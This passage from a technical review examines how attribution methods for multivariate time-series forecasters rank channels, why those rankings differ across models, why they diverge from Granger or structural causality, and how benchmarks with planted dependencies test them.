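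The shared bar stays the same because the data determine the sum of the two coefficients much more precisely than either one. The bar may still change between models if channels outside the group carry the same information. For example, recent demand reflects recent weather, so another accurate model might rely more on past demand and less on both stations. In a dataset with hundreds of related channels, it may be hard to find groups that share little information with the remaining channels.

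### Related, useful and used channels

Choi and colleagues studied forecasters with up to 883 channels and separated three meanings of importance that people often treat as one. The first is correlation. For target $i$, source channel $j$ and a future value $h$ steps ahead, they calculate

$$A_{ij}(h) = \left|\text{Corr}\big(x_j(t),\, x_i(t+h)\big)\right|$$

from the training data. The second is usefulness to a simple predictor:

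$$P_{ij} = 100\left(1 - \frac{E_{ij}}{E_i}\right)$$

Here $E_i$ is the error of a predictor that uses only the target's own history, and $E_{ij}$ is its error when it also uses channel $j$. The predictor is a ridge regression, a linear model that penalizes large coefficients. Its inputs are each history's last value, two recent averages and recent change. Choi and colleagues first remove the part of the source channel that the target's history can predict, so the score measures only added information. The third measure is how much a trained forecaster relies on the channel, as measured by the history-swapping test described earlier.

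They used nine datasets: four of road traffic, two from electricity transformers, and one each of electricity use, solar power and weather. Even by the first measure, the important channels can change with the forecast horizon. In a traffic dataset with 307 channels, almost none of the ten channels most correlated with a target one step ahead were among the ten most correlated with it 48 steps ahead.

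Choosing the most useful channels separately for each horizon, rather than using one list for all horizons, improved the ridge regression in 21 of 32 combinations of dataset and horizon. The average gain was 5.2% and the median was 1.0%. The result depended on how many candidate channels the researchers considered per target. At 48 steps in the same traffic dataset, the change was −8.8% with 64 candidates, +29.0% with 128 and +13.4% with 192.

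On the 20 combinations outside the traffic data, a small neural network given the same channels gained accuracy on much the same combinations as the ridge regression, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). When Choi and colleagues restricted iTransformer to the chosen channels, the correlation was only 0.06. That test is weaker than it looks because they blocked the other channels only in the last attention layer, after earlier layers had mixed all the channels.

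The swapping test gives more direct evidence that the most useful channels aren't necessarily the ones a model relies on. For iTransformer, the median rank correlation between a channel's usefulness and the model's reliance on it was −0.35. On ETTh1, the hourly electricity transformer data, replacing the three channels chosen as most useful for 720-step forecasts raised iTransformer's error by 0.7%, while replacing three random channels raised it by 3.5%.

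### Three forecasters with different rankings

Choi and colleagues then compared iTransformer's reliance rankings with those of two other neural forecasters, TimesNet and TimeMixer. TimesNet rearranges each series to model patterns within and between its periods, and TimeMixer combines patterns at several time scales. They tested 19 targets from the electricity, solar and ETTh1 data, using the same source channels, test windows and swaps for each model.

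| Forecasters | Median rank correlation | Overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|
| iTransformer and TimesNet | −0.091 | 0.348 |
| iTransformer and TimeMixer | −0.009 | 0.301 |
| TimesNet and TimeMixer | 0.103 | 0.357 |

The overlap is the number of channels in both top-five lists divided by the number in either. Random rankings would give about 0.33, so a value above 0.3 does not by itself show agreement. ETTh1 has only six candidate channels per target, so any two top-five lists share at least four.

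Measurement noise does not explain the disagreement. When Choi and colleagues recomputed each model's channel ranking on random halves of the test windows, the median correlation between the two halves ranged from 0.49 to 1.00 across models. On a rough calculation, even the noisiest pair of models would correlate at about 0.66 if they shared the same underlying ranking.

The rankings were less consistent over time. Across four consecutive parts of the test period, the median correlation between rankings in the electricity data was 0.01 for iTransformer and 0.03 for TimesNet, although TimesNet reached 0.95 in the solar data. The rankings also varied by forecast step, with median correlations of only 0.15 to 0.48 between different steps in a single iTransformer trained to predict 720 steps.

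The three models were not equally accurate, so the comparison does not strictly test the Rashomon effect. TimesNet's squared error was 12% to 20% higher than iTransformer's on these datasets. The study also trained each architecture only once, so some of the disagreement could come from random initialization rather than architecture. Training each one several times would separate these two causes.

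PatchTST, another neural forecaster in the study, predicts each channel from its own history alone, so every other channel contributes exactly zero to the forecast. On ETTh1 at 720 steps, its squared error was 0.4860, against 0.4859 for iTransformer. Yet replacing all the non-target channels raised iTransformer's error by 3.6%. An analyst's conclusion about whether the other channels matter at all would therefore depend on which of these two almost equally accurate models they chose.

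This does not hold everywhere. On the electricity data at 192 steps, PatchTST's error was 25% higher than iTransformer's. Choi and colleagues also found that the other channels could improve PatchTST a little. On four datasets, they trained a small correction that used all the channels and left PatchTST unchanged. It reduced the average squared error by 0.4% to 1.0%, depending on how they scaled it.

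### When many channels matter a little

A forecaster can depend heavily on the channels other than the target without depending much on any one of them. On the electricity data, replacing the histories of all 320 non-target channels together raised the squared error at the last step of iTransformer's 192-step forecasts by 53.3%. Replacing them one at a time raised it by an average of 0.029% over the channels tested. Replacing the target's own history raised it by 432%.

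Redundancy can produce this pattern. Suppose a forecaster averages 40 channels that all carry the same signal, and replacing all of them moves the forecast by $D$. Replacing one then moves it by $D/40$. If these movements are unrelated to the forecaster's existing errors, the squared error rises on average by $D^2$ when all 40 channels are replaced and by $D^2/1600$ when one is. A joint effect of 53.3% would then correspond to 0.033% per channel, which is close to the measured average. The 40 separate scores would add up to only a fortieth of the joint effect.

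The real forecaster is unlikely to be this simple, and the last-step scores are noisy. They averaged 0.029%, with a spread of 0.325 percentage points between random seeds. The error over all 192 steps is more reliable and shows a similar pattern. Replacing all the other channels raised it by 32.1%, while replacing ten raised it by 1.0% when they were chosen for their usefulness and by 0.7% when they were chosen at random. Part of the joint effect may also come from the input being unfamiliar, because the target's history no longer matches the other channels.

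The solar data have the opposite problem. At 720 steps, replacing all the other channels raised the last-step error by 19.4%, while replacing just one raised it by 8.8% on average. The effects of three average channels would therefore add up to more than the joint effect. Scoring channels separately can greatly understate or overstate how much a forecaster relies on its other channels.

These findings cover three architectures, and the comparison between models uses only six or seven targets per dataset. In the two larger datasets, the researchers tested only about 30 source channels per target, most chosen for their correlation or usefulness and ten chosen at random. The numbers may not hold for other forecasters, or even for the channels they left out.

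Any plot that ranks channels one by one can hide their joint effect. In the electricity case, every bar except the target's own would be close to zero, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the forecaster ignores the other 320 channels. Shapley values would divide the full joint effect among the channels, but 40 interchangeable channels would each get a fortieth of it, and small differences would decide their ranking. The plot also needs a bar showing the effect of replacing all channels except the target's own together.

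## Does a large contribution show that one series drives another?

A large contribution shows that the forecaster relies on a channel, but changing the quantity that channel measures may not affect the target. A series that does drive the target can also contribute nothing to its forecast. Both can happen even if the forecaster is as accurate as the data allow and the attribution is exact.

### What Granger causality measures

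In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a definition of causation that relies only on forecasts. A series Granger-causes the target if its past improves the best forecast of the target beyond what the past of all the other series, including the target itself, already provides. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, writes this as a comparison of error variances, which for a channel $a$ is

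$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} < \sigma^2_{\text{all except } a}$$

Each side is the error variance of the best forecast from the channels named. A common measure of strength is the logarithm of the ratio of the larger variance to the smaller, which is zero if $a$ does not improve the forecast. Some tests use only two series at a time, which makes false links more likely.

*One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) calls this predictive causality and contrasts it with structural causality, which concerns the effect of changing a series from outside.

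A contribution differs from both because it describes a single forecast from a single model. When station A reads its baseline of 10 degrees, it contributes zero to that hour's demand forecast. Its readings may still improve the forecasts over a whole year, in which case A Granger-causes demand.

### A full weight with no effect

Suppose that rain in the hills reaches a stream after one hour and a separate river after two. Nobody measures the rain, $z$. The stream's flow is channel $a$ and the river's flow is the target $y$. With every series measured from its mean,

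$$a_t = z_{t-1}, \qquad y_t = z_{t-2}$$

The river's next value is $y_{t+1} = z_{t-1} = a_t$, so the best forecast is the stream's current flow. Channel $a$ has a weight of 1 and the forecast has no error. If each hour's rain is unrelated to the rain in other hours, the river's own past does not help predict its next value, so $a$ Granger-causes $y$. When the stream is 10 above its mean, it contributes +10.

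Suppose an engineer diverts water from the stream until its flow returns to its mean. The forecast falls by 10, but the river still rises by 10, because the stream never fed it. As in Rozenfeld's account of marginal Shapley values, the +10 measures how changing the model's input affects the forecast, not how changing the stream affects the river.

The size of the contribution doesn't show whether one series drives another either. If the stream's gauge adds random errors with the same variance as the rain, the best weight on the stream falls to 0.5, although the causal relationships are the same. If the analyst then adds an accurate rain gauge, that weight falls to zero.

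The two delays don't have to differ. If rain reached both gauges after one hour and tended to last for several hours, each noisy gauge would help to forecast the other, so they would Granger-cause each other. In Elvira's medical example, breathing affects both heart rate and blood pressure, so an analysis that leaves out breathing may find a false link between the other two.

More data makes such links look stronger. Elvira simulated a chain of five series, each feeding the next, and hid the third. A Granger test then indicated a direct link from the second series to the fourth, and its test statistic rose from 19.1 with 2,000 time steps to 799.8 with 50,000. Changing the second series would change the fourth, so that link is causal but indirect. The stream has no effect on the river, but its link would also strengthen with more data, because the stream does predict the river.

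Data from more regions may not show whether one series drives another. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a retailer whose sales in two product categories both depend on unrecorded consumer sentiment. If sentiment affects sales the same way in every region, the false causal link between the categories is as stable across regions as a real one.

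### Drivers that contribute nothing

*Quantifying causal influences* (2012) discusses two series that copy each other:

$$x_{t+1} = y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = x_t$$

Setting $x$ to a new value completely changes $y$ one step later. But $x_t$ is a copy of $y_{t-1}$, so past values of $y$ forecast it perfectly and $x$ does not Granger-cause $y$. As with the two weather stations, $x$ can therefore get all of the contribution in one perfect forecaster and none in another.

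The copying can be much harder to spot. Butler and colleagues give this example, in which $X$ drives $Y$ but $Y$ has no effect on $X$:

$$X_t = 3.9\,X_{t-1}(1 - X_{t-1})$$

$$Y_t = 3.7\,Y_{t-1}(1 - Y_{t-1} - 0.2\,X_{t-1})$$

If $Y$ moves from 0.5 to 0.777, the second equation implies that $X$ was 0.4, and the first equation then gives the current value of $X$, 0.936. The last two values of $Y$ therefore contain everything that $X$ could add to the next forecast.

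A forecaster can also use another channel in place of the one that drives the target. *Mask2Cause* (Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani, 2026) describes a series $Z$ that copies $X$ one step later and then drives $Y$. The forecaster can use an older value of $X$ instead of $Z$ without losing accuracy, and $Z$ then contributes nothing.

These examples only work when the relationships are exact. In most real data, because of random variation, the true driver contains some information that the other inputs don't. For example, in the German load forecasts, yesterday's load reflected yesterday's weather, but temperature still received a small share.

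Errors in measuring the driver reduce its contribution further. Elvira added noise to all five series of the chain, without hiding any of them. At the highest noise level, the expected coefficient for each true link shrank from 0.60 to between 0.13 and 0.19, and a Granger test on 500 time steps found only 38% of the links.

A driver whose influence passes through another channel can also score zero. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that this score is right because the model has learned no direct dependence on the driver. That makes sense for mapping direct links, but an operator who can control only the first series in a chain needs to know its total effect, which may be large.

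### Can a forecaster's weights reveal the links?

Some researchers hope that a network trained only to forecast will learn the real links as a by-product. Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, started from a promising result of this kind. They trained Mamba, a neural network for sequences, to predict the next time step. They then multiplied its output weights by its input weights:

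$$S = |W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}}|$$

They read the entry in row $i$, column $j$ as the strength of the link from series $j$ to series $i$. On simulated linear data, these scores seemed to recover the Granger links reliably. Adding data from simulated interventions seemed to help further, with $p < 10^{-5}$ in all 12 settings, but the claim then failed five controls.

One control replaced Mamba with a linear model of matched capacity, which did as well as Mamba or better on all six simulated datasets. On a chaotic system of three series, the linear model had an AUROC of 0.94 for finding links, the same measure used for NAVAR, compared with 0.52 for Mamba. Another control compared the weights with tuned linear regressions. The weights found links better than the best regression in only 6 of 48 tests and never forecast better.

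The third control used three outside benchmarks. The cleanest was Lorenz-96, a simplified simulation of the atmosphere whose equations specify the true links. On it, Mamba's weights scored 0.722, a simple pairwise Granger test scored 0.979, and PCMCI scored 0.986. PCMCI is a causal-discovery method that tests whether two series remain related after accounting for the likely causes of each. But PCMCI+, a later version, scored only 0.669, so methods designed for causal discovery don't always score well.

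The climate benchmark was much less reliable. It has six monthly indices, and its initial list of true links included links in both directions between the El Niño index (ENSO) and SOI. Both measure the same physical signal, with opposite signs, so a method can easily find these links without discovering anything about causes. With them included, the pairwise Granger test ranked first of six methods, at 0.819. On the corrected list it ranked last, at 0.605, while Mamba's weights rose from fourth to first, at 0.864.

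Lade and colleagues attribute this reversal to the two removed links, but the number of links in their table falls from six to three, so at least one other link must also have been removed. Only three of the 30 possible links are true, so each score is based on 81 comparisons between a true link and a false one. Neither ranking is good evidence about the methods, and Lade and colleagues also warn against reading the corrected ranking as a causal-discovery result.

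The fourth control concerned the interventions. The original test compared a dataset with a larger one that also contained the interventions, and about 60% of the apparent advantage came from having more data. The interventions were also unusual, because they replaced a series with fresh random values at every step. When Lade and colleagues instead held the series constant, as is standard, the advantage was significant in only 3 of 12 settings and averaged 0.002.

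The last control applied the random interventions to other methods, using matched amounts of data. The pairwise Granger test also improved, by 0.095 with 30 series, while the weights improved by 0.026 to 0.054. The remaining effect was therefore not specific to neural forecasters.

This study uses model weights rather than Shapley values, so 0.722 is not a score for a contribution plot. For a linear model the two are closely related, because $S$ holds the absolute values of the coefficients that determine the contributions. In Mamba, $S$ leaves out everything between the input and output layers, so part of the failure may come from how the researchers read the network rather than from what it learned.

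The same controls apply to contributions. Testing a claim that contributions reveal causes requires comparing them with a plain linear model and a dedicated causal method, on the same amount of data. The test also requires a list of true links that does not count one signal as two.

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, make the case for reading links from ordinary forecasters. Their method traces each forecast back through all the layers of the network. They prove that, if the noise is normal with constant variance, the value of series $j$ at lag $\ell$ is a direct cause of series $i$ exactly when

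$$E\left[\left(\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_{j,t-\ell}}\right)^2\right] > 0$$

where $f_i$ is the best possible forecast of series $i$. In their simulations, the method found links about as well as established methods or better.

The proof assumes that no hidden cause creates false dependencies. The river forecast has a gradient of 1 with respect to the stream, so the stream passes the test. Only the unmeasured rain makes the conclusion wrong, and the gradient cannot show this.

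### Forecasters built to expose links

*UnCLe* (2025) describes the standard neural approach to Granger causality as training a forecaster and then inferring the links from it. Some forecasters make the second step easier by design, as NAVAR does with its separate function for each channel. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021), in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, present GVAR, which keeps the form of a vector autoregression but lets neural networks choose the coefficients at each time step:

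$$x_t = \sum_k \Psi_k(x_{t-k})\, x_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t$$

The coefficients in $\Psi_k$ can vary over time, and their signs allow GVAR to distinguish a series that raises the target from one that lowers it. But each coefficient depends on all the channels, so, as with GATSM, a single term does not equal the effect of resetting one channel.

Marcinkevičs and Vogt decide which links to keep by training a second model on the same data in reverse time order. A real link from $a$ to $y$ should then run from $y$ to $a$, and they choose the cut-off at which the two models agree best. This check would not catch the false link from the stream to the river. In reversed data, the river's flow comes an hour before the matching flow in the stream, so the link flips as a real one would.

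Mask2Cause builds the links into the forecaster itself. It treats each channel's history as one unit and gives each pair of channels a gate, $\hat{A}_{ij}$, between 0 and 1. The gate changes the attention score of channel $j$ in the forecast of channel $i$:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \log(\hat{A}_{ij} + \delta)$$

The fraction is the ordinary attention score, and $\delta$ is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Because attention layers exponentiate their scores, the gate in effect multiplies the channel's weight. Training penalizes open gates, so a gate tends to stay open only if the channel improves the forecasts. The gates then serve as the list of links, so no separate attribution step is needed.

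Muhammad and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 on Lorenz-96 and on simulated linear data. Their model always keeps the gate from each series to itself open, which may raise these scores if the benchmarks count such links. Scores were much lower on gene data with only 21 time steps, between 0.53 and 0.70. *CausalMoE* (2026), a billion-scale model that adds signals from a language model, reports leading results on its five benchmarks.

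Mask2Cause can also find drivers that contribute nothing to an ordinary forecast. A series may make the target more volatile without moving its average, as when turbulence in one market spreads to another, and using such a series doesn't reduce a model's squared error. On simulated data in which every link between different series was of this kind, the version of Mask2Cause trained on squared error scored 0.521, close to chance, while a version that also predicts the target's variance scored 1.000.

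The gates don't replace a contribution plot, though. Each gate is a single unsigned number for the whole dataset, and the gates don't add up to any forecast. If the model has more than one attention layer, a channel's information can still reach the target through a third channel when the direct gate is closed.

### When the links can be read as causes

Muhammad and colleagues list five assumptions that a causal reading of their links requires.

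| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| No hidden common causes | The stream appears to drive the river |
| No channel is an exact function of others | A copy takes the place of the true driver |
| Every effect takes at least one time step | Effects within a step appear as false links or none |
| Effects never cancel exactly | A real driver leaves no trace in the data |
| The links are stable and the input window is long enough | The model mixes periods or misses older causes |

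Elvira adds that the measurements must be accurate and frequent enough. Suppose we keep only every second reading in the earlier chain, where z feeds x and x feeds y. The weights between the remaining readings are those of $A^2$, so z appears to drive y directly and x appears to play no part.

An accurate forecast does not rule out a hidden cause, as the perfect river forecast showed. Muhammad and colleagues tested the effect of hidden causes by adding a hidden series that drove 4 of 10 visible ones. On linear data, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to about 0.80, and false links among the four affected series scored 10% to 22% higher than other false links. On Lorenz-96, the hidden series made almost no difference, so the harm from a hidden cause depends on the system.

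Zaytsev, Kuskova and Coppedge (2026), in *From Causal Discovery to Dynamic Causal Inference in Neural Time Series*, are more cautious. They learn a network of Granger links from data on democracy in many countries, keep the links whose removal makes forecasts on new data worse, and treat the result as a causal hypothesis. They then restrict a second model to those links and check whether its responses to simulated shocks are stable and plausible. This check can expose a badly behaved model, but a false link from a hidden cause could still be kept, because removing it would also make the forecasts worse.

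Real interventions provide stronger evidence. In the retail example, a promotion in some regions might change how sales in one category affect sales in another. A genuine link would change in those regions, but a false link due to consumer sentiment would not. Zhang and colleagues use this difference in their GRACE method, which does not require data on where the promotions ran.

For a linear model, GRACE provably can identify the regions where a link changed, provided that the link changed in at least one region but fewer than half of them, and that the change is large enough. The proof also assumes that the hidden cause affects the estimated links in the same way in every region. If no promotion ever affects a particular link, comparing regions cannot show whether that link is real, however many regions supply data.

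## Can attributions recover dependencies planted in the data?

An experimenter who writes the equations for an artificial dataset knows which channels drive the target, at which lags and in which direction, so the true links are not open to dispute as they were with the climate indices. The experimenter trains a forecaster on the data and checks whether the explanation attributes its forecasts to the planted channels.

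### Two reference answers

We can check an attribution against the equations that produced the data (the generator) or against the function that the trained model computes. If demand in the generator depends on station A but the model has learned to use station B instead, an attribution of zero for A describes the model correctly but not the generator.

*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), a paper on software for planting signals in time series, describes the usual safeguard, which is that an accurate model probably relies on the planted signal if the data contain no other useful information. Baer warns that this reasoning fails when the generator accidentally leaves another clue the model can use, such as a difference in the statistics of the series.

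Accuracy is easy to judge on artificial data, because the experimenter knows the size of the noise and therefore the lowest error any forecaster could reach. If the error on held-out data is well above that level, the model has missed part of the relation, and a missing bar in the attribution plot may correctly show that the model doesn't use that channel. Experimenters should check this before they judge the attribution method.

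A low forecast error doesn't show that a model has learned the planted dependencies, though. Marcinkevičs and Vogt compared several models on simulated populations of predators and prey. An attention-based network called TCDF forecast about as accurately as their own model, GVAR, with errors of 0.111 and 0.119. But TCDF found no links between species, while GVAR found almost all of them. A population's own recent size is probably enough for a good forecast one step ahead, so a model can leave out the other species with little loss of accuracy.

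The same problem may explain why SHAPformer gave too little importance to the month in its test on artificial load data. Hertel and colleagues suggest that the month's effect was too small to stand out from the noise. The generator also shifts the whole two-week series by the same amount for a given month, so the model can infer the shift from the past week's load. SHAPformer's error was 0.060, against 0.059 for an ordinary Transformer, but we can't tell from these errors whether the model learned the month's effect.

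Comparing two methods on one model avoids this ambiguity, because a difference between their results cannot come from what the model learned. The artificial load data included two covariates that were pure noise. For the ordinary Transformer, a method that samples each cell separately assigned them almost no importance, while one that replaces whole groups of cells assigned them some.

### The right time step but the wrong channel

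Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) used classifiers instead of forecasters in an early benchmark, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They generated 50 channels of 50 time steps each, with no relation to the class. In most datasets, they then added 1 to a chosen block of cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. Combining ten layouts with seven kinds of background series gave 70 datasets, and the reported results come from networks with accuracy above 95%.

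Most combinations of network and attribution method failed to pick out the planted cells. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and several other methods often found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every channel at those steps. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method, and for a standard recurrent network the methods did little better than random scores.

Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring time and channel separately. Their procedure hides each time step in turn and measures how much the whole map of scores changes. At the steps where the change is large, it then hides each channel in turn and multiplies the channel's score by the time step's score. For gradients on a convolutional network, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) from 0.331 to 0.399 in one layout and from 0.225 to 0.335 in another, but both values were still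 low.

These scores compare the maps with where the generator placed the signal. A plain gradient is the network's exact sensitivity to a cell, so a large gradient on a noise channel means that the network responds to that channel. A classifier can respond to noise and still classify accurately when more than a third of the 2,500 cells carry the same signal, as they did in the larger layouts. It can also ignore many of the planted cells, as Ismail and colleagues acknowledge. The benchmark is good evidence that gradient maps locate the signal poorly, but weaker evidence that they misdescribe what the network responds to.

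Later tests used forecasters and planted the signal in fewer cells. Some also compared the attributions with the exact values for the trained model, which helps to show whether errors come from the attribution method or from a badly trained network.

### Finding planted lags

Zhao and colleagues tested TempShap on a recurrent network that read eight channels over 24 time steps. The target depended on one channel at positions 8 to 11 of the input window and on another at positions 16 to 19, counting from 0 for the oldest reading. TempShap ranked both channels above the other six. Its average positions for the two channels, weighted by the size of each position's contribution, were 9.7 and 17.0, compared with planted averages of 9.5 and 17.5.

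Both errors are towards 11.5, the middle of the window. We would expect this if about a tenth of each channel's total were spread evenly over all 24 positions, since 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 11.5 = 9.7. An average position near the middle could therefore come from a signal there or from contributions spread evenly across the window.

In a smaller test, with two channels and six time steps, Zhao and colleagues could calculate exact Shapley values from all 4,096 coalitions. The planted average position was 2.5. The exact values and TempShap's estimates both gave 2.54, so sampling orderings did not cause the remaining gap. In two further tests, the planted effect shrank by 15% with each step of the horizon, and the estimated influence followed the same decline.

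Another test used linear forecasters fitted to real weather, transformer and exchange-rate data. Each channel's exact contribution to these forecasts can be calculated from the coefficients, and TempShap's estimates matched these values on all three datasets, with a correlation of 1.00. The test checks attributions against the model itself, but success was almost guaranteed because the forecasters were linear. The result confirms that the code works but is weak evidence that TempShap is accurate for neural forecasters.

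A comparison with other methods used slightly narrower signals, with average positions of 9 and 17.

| Method | First channel (true: 9) | Second channel (true: 17) | Both in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempShap | 9.4 | 16.4 | yes |
| PAX-TS | 9.4 | 15.2 | yes |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | 13.0 | 11.5 | no |

TempShap and PAX-TS used the same number of model evaluations and did equally well on the first channel. GroupSegment-SHAP missed both positions, but the data suit it badly. The eight channels form two correlated blocks, and the method merges related channels into one player. The readings are also independent from one time step to the next, so no change in distribution marks where a segment should begin. WindowSHAP got no positions because Zhao and colleagues ran it with windows that cover all channels at once, unlike the original version.

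### A benchmark with decoys

In *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) present IB-Forecast, a forecaster that produces its own explanation. It removes each channel's level, scale and usual daily pattern, cuts the remainder into short patches, and opens gates for only a small share of them. The forecast uses only the patches with open gates and the removed patterns, which the model adds back at the end.

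To test whether the gates open in the right places, they generated windows of four channels, with 96 past steps $X$ and 24 future steps $Y$:

$$X_{t,c} = \mu_c + s_c\big[\text{cycle} + \text{background} + z_c\, r_c(t) + \text{noise}\big]$$

$$Y_{t,c} = \mu_c + s_c\big[\text{cycle} + z_c\, g_c(t) + \text{noise}\big]$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $s_c$ are a random level and scale, $r_c$ is a planted event and $g_c$ is its effect on the future. The switch $z_c$ is 1 in half of the cases and 0 in the rest. The background appears only in the past, so a good explanation should leave it out.

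The event is a six-step bump in the pulse version and a 24-step ramp in the trend version. The decoy version adds a weaker, noisier copy of the pulse elsewhere in the same channel, and any attribution to the copy counts as an error. Zheng and colleagues report the AUROC for telling planted cells from unplanted ones. They also report precision (the share of highlighted cells that are planted) and recall (the share of planted cells that are highlighted), each averaged over a range of cut-offs.

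| Explanation | Pulse | Decoy | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's gates | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.689 |
| PatchDecomp's contributions | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.554 |
| Replacing one patch at a time | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.650 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.839 | 0.775 | 0.637 |
| Plain gradients | 0.846 | 0.769 | 0.602 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer's weights | 0.549 | 0.493 | 0.515 |

IB-Forecast had the highest AUROC in every version, and its recall on pulses was 0.79, compared with 0.62 for PatchDecomp. Its precision was lower, at 0.47, compared with 0.76 for PatchDecomp and 0.71 for replacing one patch at a time. Only about 3% of the cells in the pulse data are planted, so a method can rank most planted cells highly and still highlight many that were not planted. The Temporal Fusion Transformer's weights did little better than chance, which supports the earlier caution about reading such weights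 as importance.

The decoy result depends on which reference answer we choose. The planted pulse is noisy, so a second copy can improve the forecast, and Zheng and colleagues say that PatchDecomp's forecaster uses it. PatchDecomp's contributions may therefore describe its model correctly. That model also had a much lower squared error on the pulse data, about 0.16 compared with 0.30 for IB-Forecast.

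Whether IB-Forecast rejects the decoy also depends on a training weight that penalizes open gates. At 0.1, the value used for the table, AUROC on the decoy data is 0.85 to 0.88. At 0.02, the model selects the decoy, so AUROC falls to between 0.09 and 0.36. Most of the models for real data use 0.02. Their other settings also differ from those in the benchmark, so they may not select decoys in the same way, but the benchmark does not show that they ignore them.

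The benchmark's main limitation for a plot of one bar per channel comes from the second equation, which makes each channel's future depend only on that channel's own past. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method finds the right moment within a channel, but it cannot show whether the method credits the right channel when one series drives another.

### Recovering the sign

Marcinkevičs and Vogt tested how well GVAR recovers the signs of links in their simulated populations of ten prey species and ten predator species. Each predator species hunts two prey species. More prey raises the number of predators, and more predators lowers the number of prey, so the generator fixes the sign of every link. They took each sign from GVAR's median coefficient over time and scored the signs by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on true links and on absent ones (guessing scores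 0.5).

| Model | Positive links | Negative links |
|---|---|---|
| GVAR | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| cMLP, a network with penalized input weights | 0.889 | 0.846 |
| Linear vector autoregression | 0.845 | 0.781 |
| TCDF | 0.538 | 0.504 |

The linear model was poor at identifying which links existed, with a balanced accuracy of 0.635, but it got most of the signs right. In a second test, on four series with linear links, it beat GVAR on signs, scoring at least 0.99 for each sign while GVAR scored 0.92 and 0.93. GVAR's advantage is therefore specific to nonlinear data.

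These scores concern the signs of coefficients. A contribution can have the opposite sign, so a contribution plot needs a different test.

### A test with four channels

A reader can check an attribution method on a small vector autoregression before trusting it on real data. In the following system, $d$ is the true driver, $k$ is a near-copy of it, $u$ affects the target only through $d$, and $n$ is noise:

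$$u_t = \varepsilon^u_t, \qquad d_t = 0.8\,u_{t-1} + 0.6\,\varepsilon^d_t$$

$$k_t = 0.95\,d_t + 0.312\,\varepsilon^k_t, \qquad n_t = \varepsilon^n_t$$

$$y_t = 2\,d_{t-3} + \varepsilon^y_t$$

Every $\varepsilon$ is independent normal noise with a variance of 1. The four channels then also have a variance of 1, and the correlation between $d$ and $k$ is 0.95. The forecaster reads the last six values of all five series, including $y$, and predicts the next value of $y$.

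The held-out error shows what the model has learned. A forecaster that uses $d$ correctly has a mean squared error of 1. The best forecaster that uses only $k$ has an error of 1.39, one that uses only $u$ has 2.44, and one that uses none of them has 5. A model that gives $d$ and $k$ a weight of 1 each has an error of 1.10. With 5,000 held-out steps, the error varies by chance by only about 0.02, so even the difference of 0.10 between this model and the correct one is detectable.

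Suppose that the relevant readings of all four channels are 1, one standard deviation above the mean. The forecast is then 2 above the baseline forecast. A forecaster that has learned the true weights should have these Shapley values:

| Channel | Relevant lag | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d$, the driver | 3 | 2 | 0.75 |
| $k$, the near-copy | 3 | 0 | 0.70 |
| $u$, acting through $d$ | 4 | 0 | 0.55 |
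| $n$, noise | none | 0 | 0 |

The marginal column contains the model's coefficients times the readings. The conditional column depends on the expected value of $d$ given the visible channels, which is 0.8 given $u$, 0.95 given $k$ and 0.994 given both. Doubling these numbers gives the values of the coalitions, and averaging each channel's contribution over the six orders of the three related channels gives the conditional column. The target's own history gets zero under both rules because the driver's readings are unrelated from one step to the next.

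A bar of 0.55 for $u$ is therefore correct for a conditional method and an error for a marginal one. If the trained model has split its weight equally between $d$ and $k$, the correct marginal values are 1 and 1. To check whether it has, we can change the reading of $d$ at lag 3, hold everything else fixed and see whether the forecast moves by 2 per unit. It is also worth running the attribution software first on an ordinary linear regression, whose exact marginal contributions are available for comparison.

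Each part of the answer needs its own score:

- **Channel:** Measure the average distance between the contributions and their expected values over a few hundred held-out windows. A ranking is too crude, since the conditional values of $d$ and $k$ are almost equal and their order will change from window to window. The average size of the bar for $n$ shows how large a contribution can be by accident.
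- **Lag:** Calculate the share of the driver's absolute contributions that falls on lag 3. Baer includes a similar measure, relevance mass accuracy. An average lag would be misleading here, because contributions spread evenly over all six lags average 3.5, only half a step from the truth.
- **Sign:** For a marginal method, the driver's contribution should be positive when its reading is above the mean and negative when it is below. Repeat the test with a coefficient of −2, where the signs should reverse.

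Forecasting four steps ahead gives a second test on the same data. The relevant value of $d$ has not happened yet, so the best forecast is 1.6 times the latest value of $u$. Under both rules, $u$ should get the whole contribution and $d$ and $k$ none. A method that still favours the driver does not reflect the change of horizon, unless the model's held-out error is well above 2.44.

### From planted data to real series

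Passing such a test shows that a method can work when the relation is strong and the information is concentrated in one place. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) planted short, self-contained patterns to study one cause at a time, and they note that real series may have more complex dependencies over time.

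The planted test of TempShap used readings that were independent over time, so only the planted positions held the information. But an hourly temperature is usually close to the one before it, and a forecaster can use either. On the real datasets, Zhao and colleagues found that most profiles of influence over time were nearly flat, with average positions between 11.4 and 14.3, close to the middle of the window. The method's success in finding planted lags does not make these averages informative.

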